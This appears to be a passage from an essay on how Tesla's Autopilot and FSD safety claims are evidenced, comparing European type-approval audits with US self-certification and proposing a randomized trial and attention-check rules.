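Europe already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Tesla compiled its road-by-road figures because it needed exemptions from European rules, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent months checking the data with the company. The audit checked whether Tesla had counted and classified the collisions properly, but it couldn't correct for differences between drivers and conditions. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, buyers got Autopilot for a decade without any comparable evidence.

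People usually object that requiring proof in advance would delay technology that saves lives, since serious crashes are so rare that measuring them takes hundreds of millions of miles. This is a good reason to let a company start selling a promising system on limited roads with strict monitoring, but it doesn't excuse Tesla's lack of proof, because its customers drove nearly two billion miles on FSD in 2025. Koopman points out that Tesla still doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths.

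Tesla could also run a much better test by offering a free month of FSD to a random selection of owners and comparing their crashes with those of owners who didn't get the offer. The comparison would include all crashes, whether or not the system was on. Random selection would even out differences in roads, weather and drivers between the groups. At the rate for manual driving, a million owners who each drive 10,000 miles a year would have about 420 major collisions in a month. With a million owners in each group, a reduction of a fifth would probably be visible within a month or two.

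Those who say that Autopilot or FSD causes more crashes than it prevents also have to prove it, and they haven't. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. A regulator would need better evidence than anyone has published to justify banning these systems outright, but could justify requiring a working attention check by showing only that drivers can stop watching without the car detecting it and that a better check is available at a reasonable cost.
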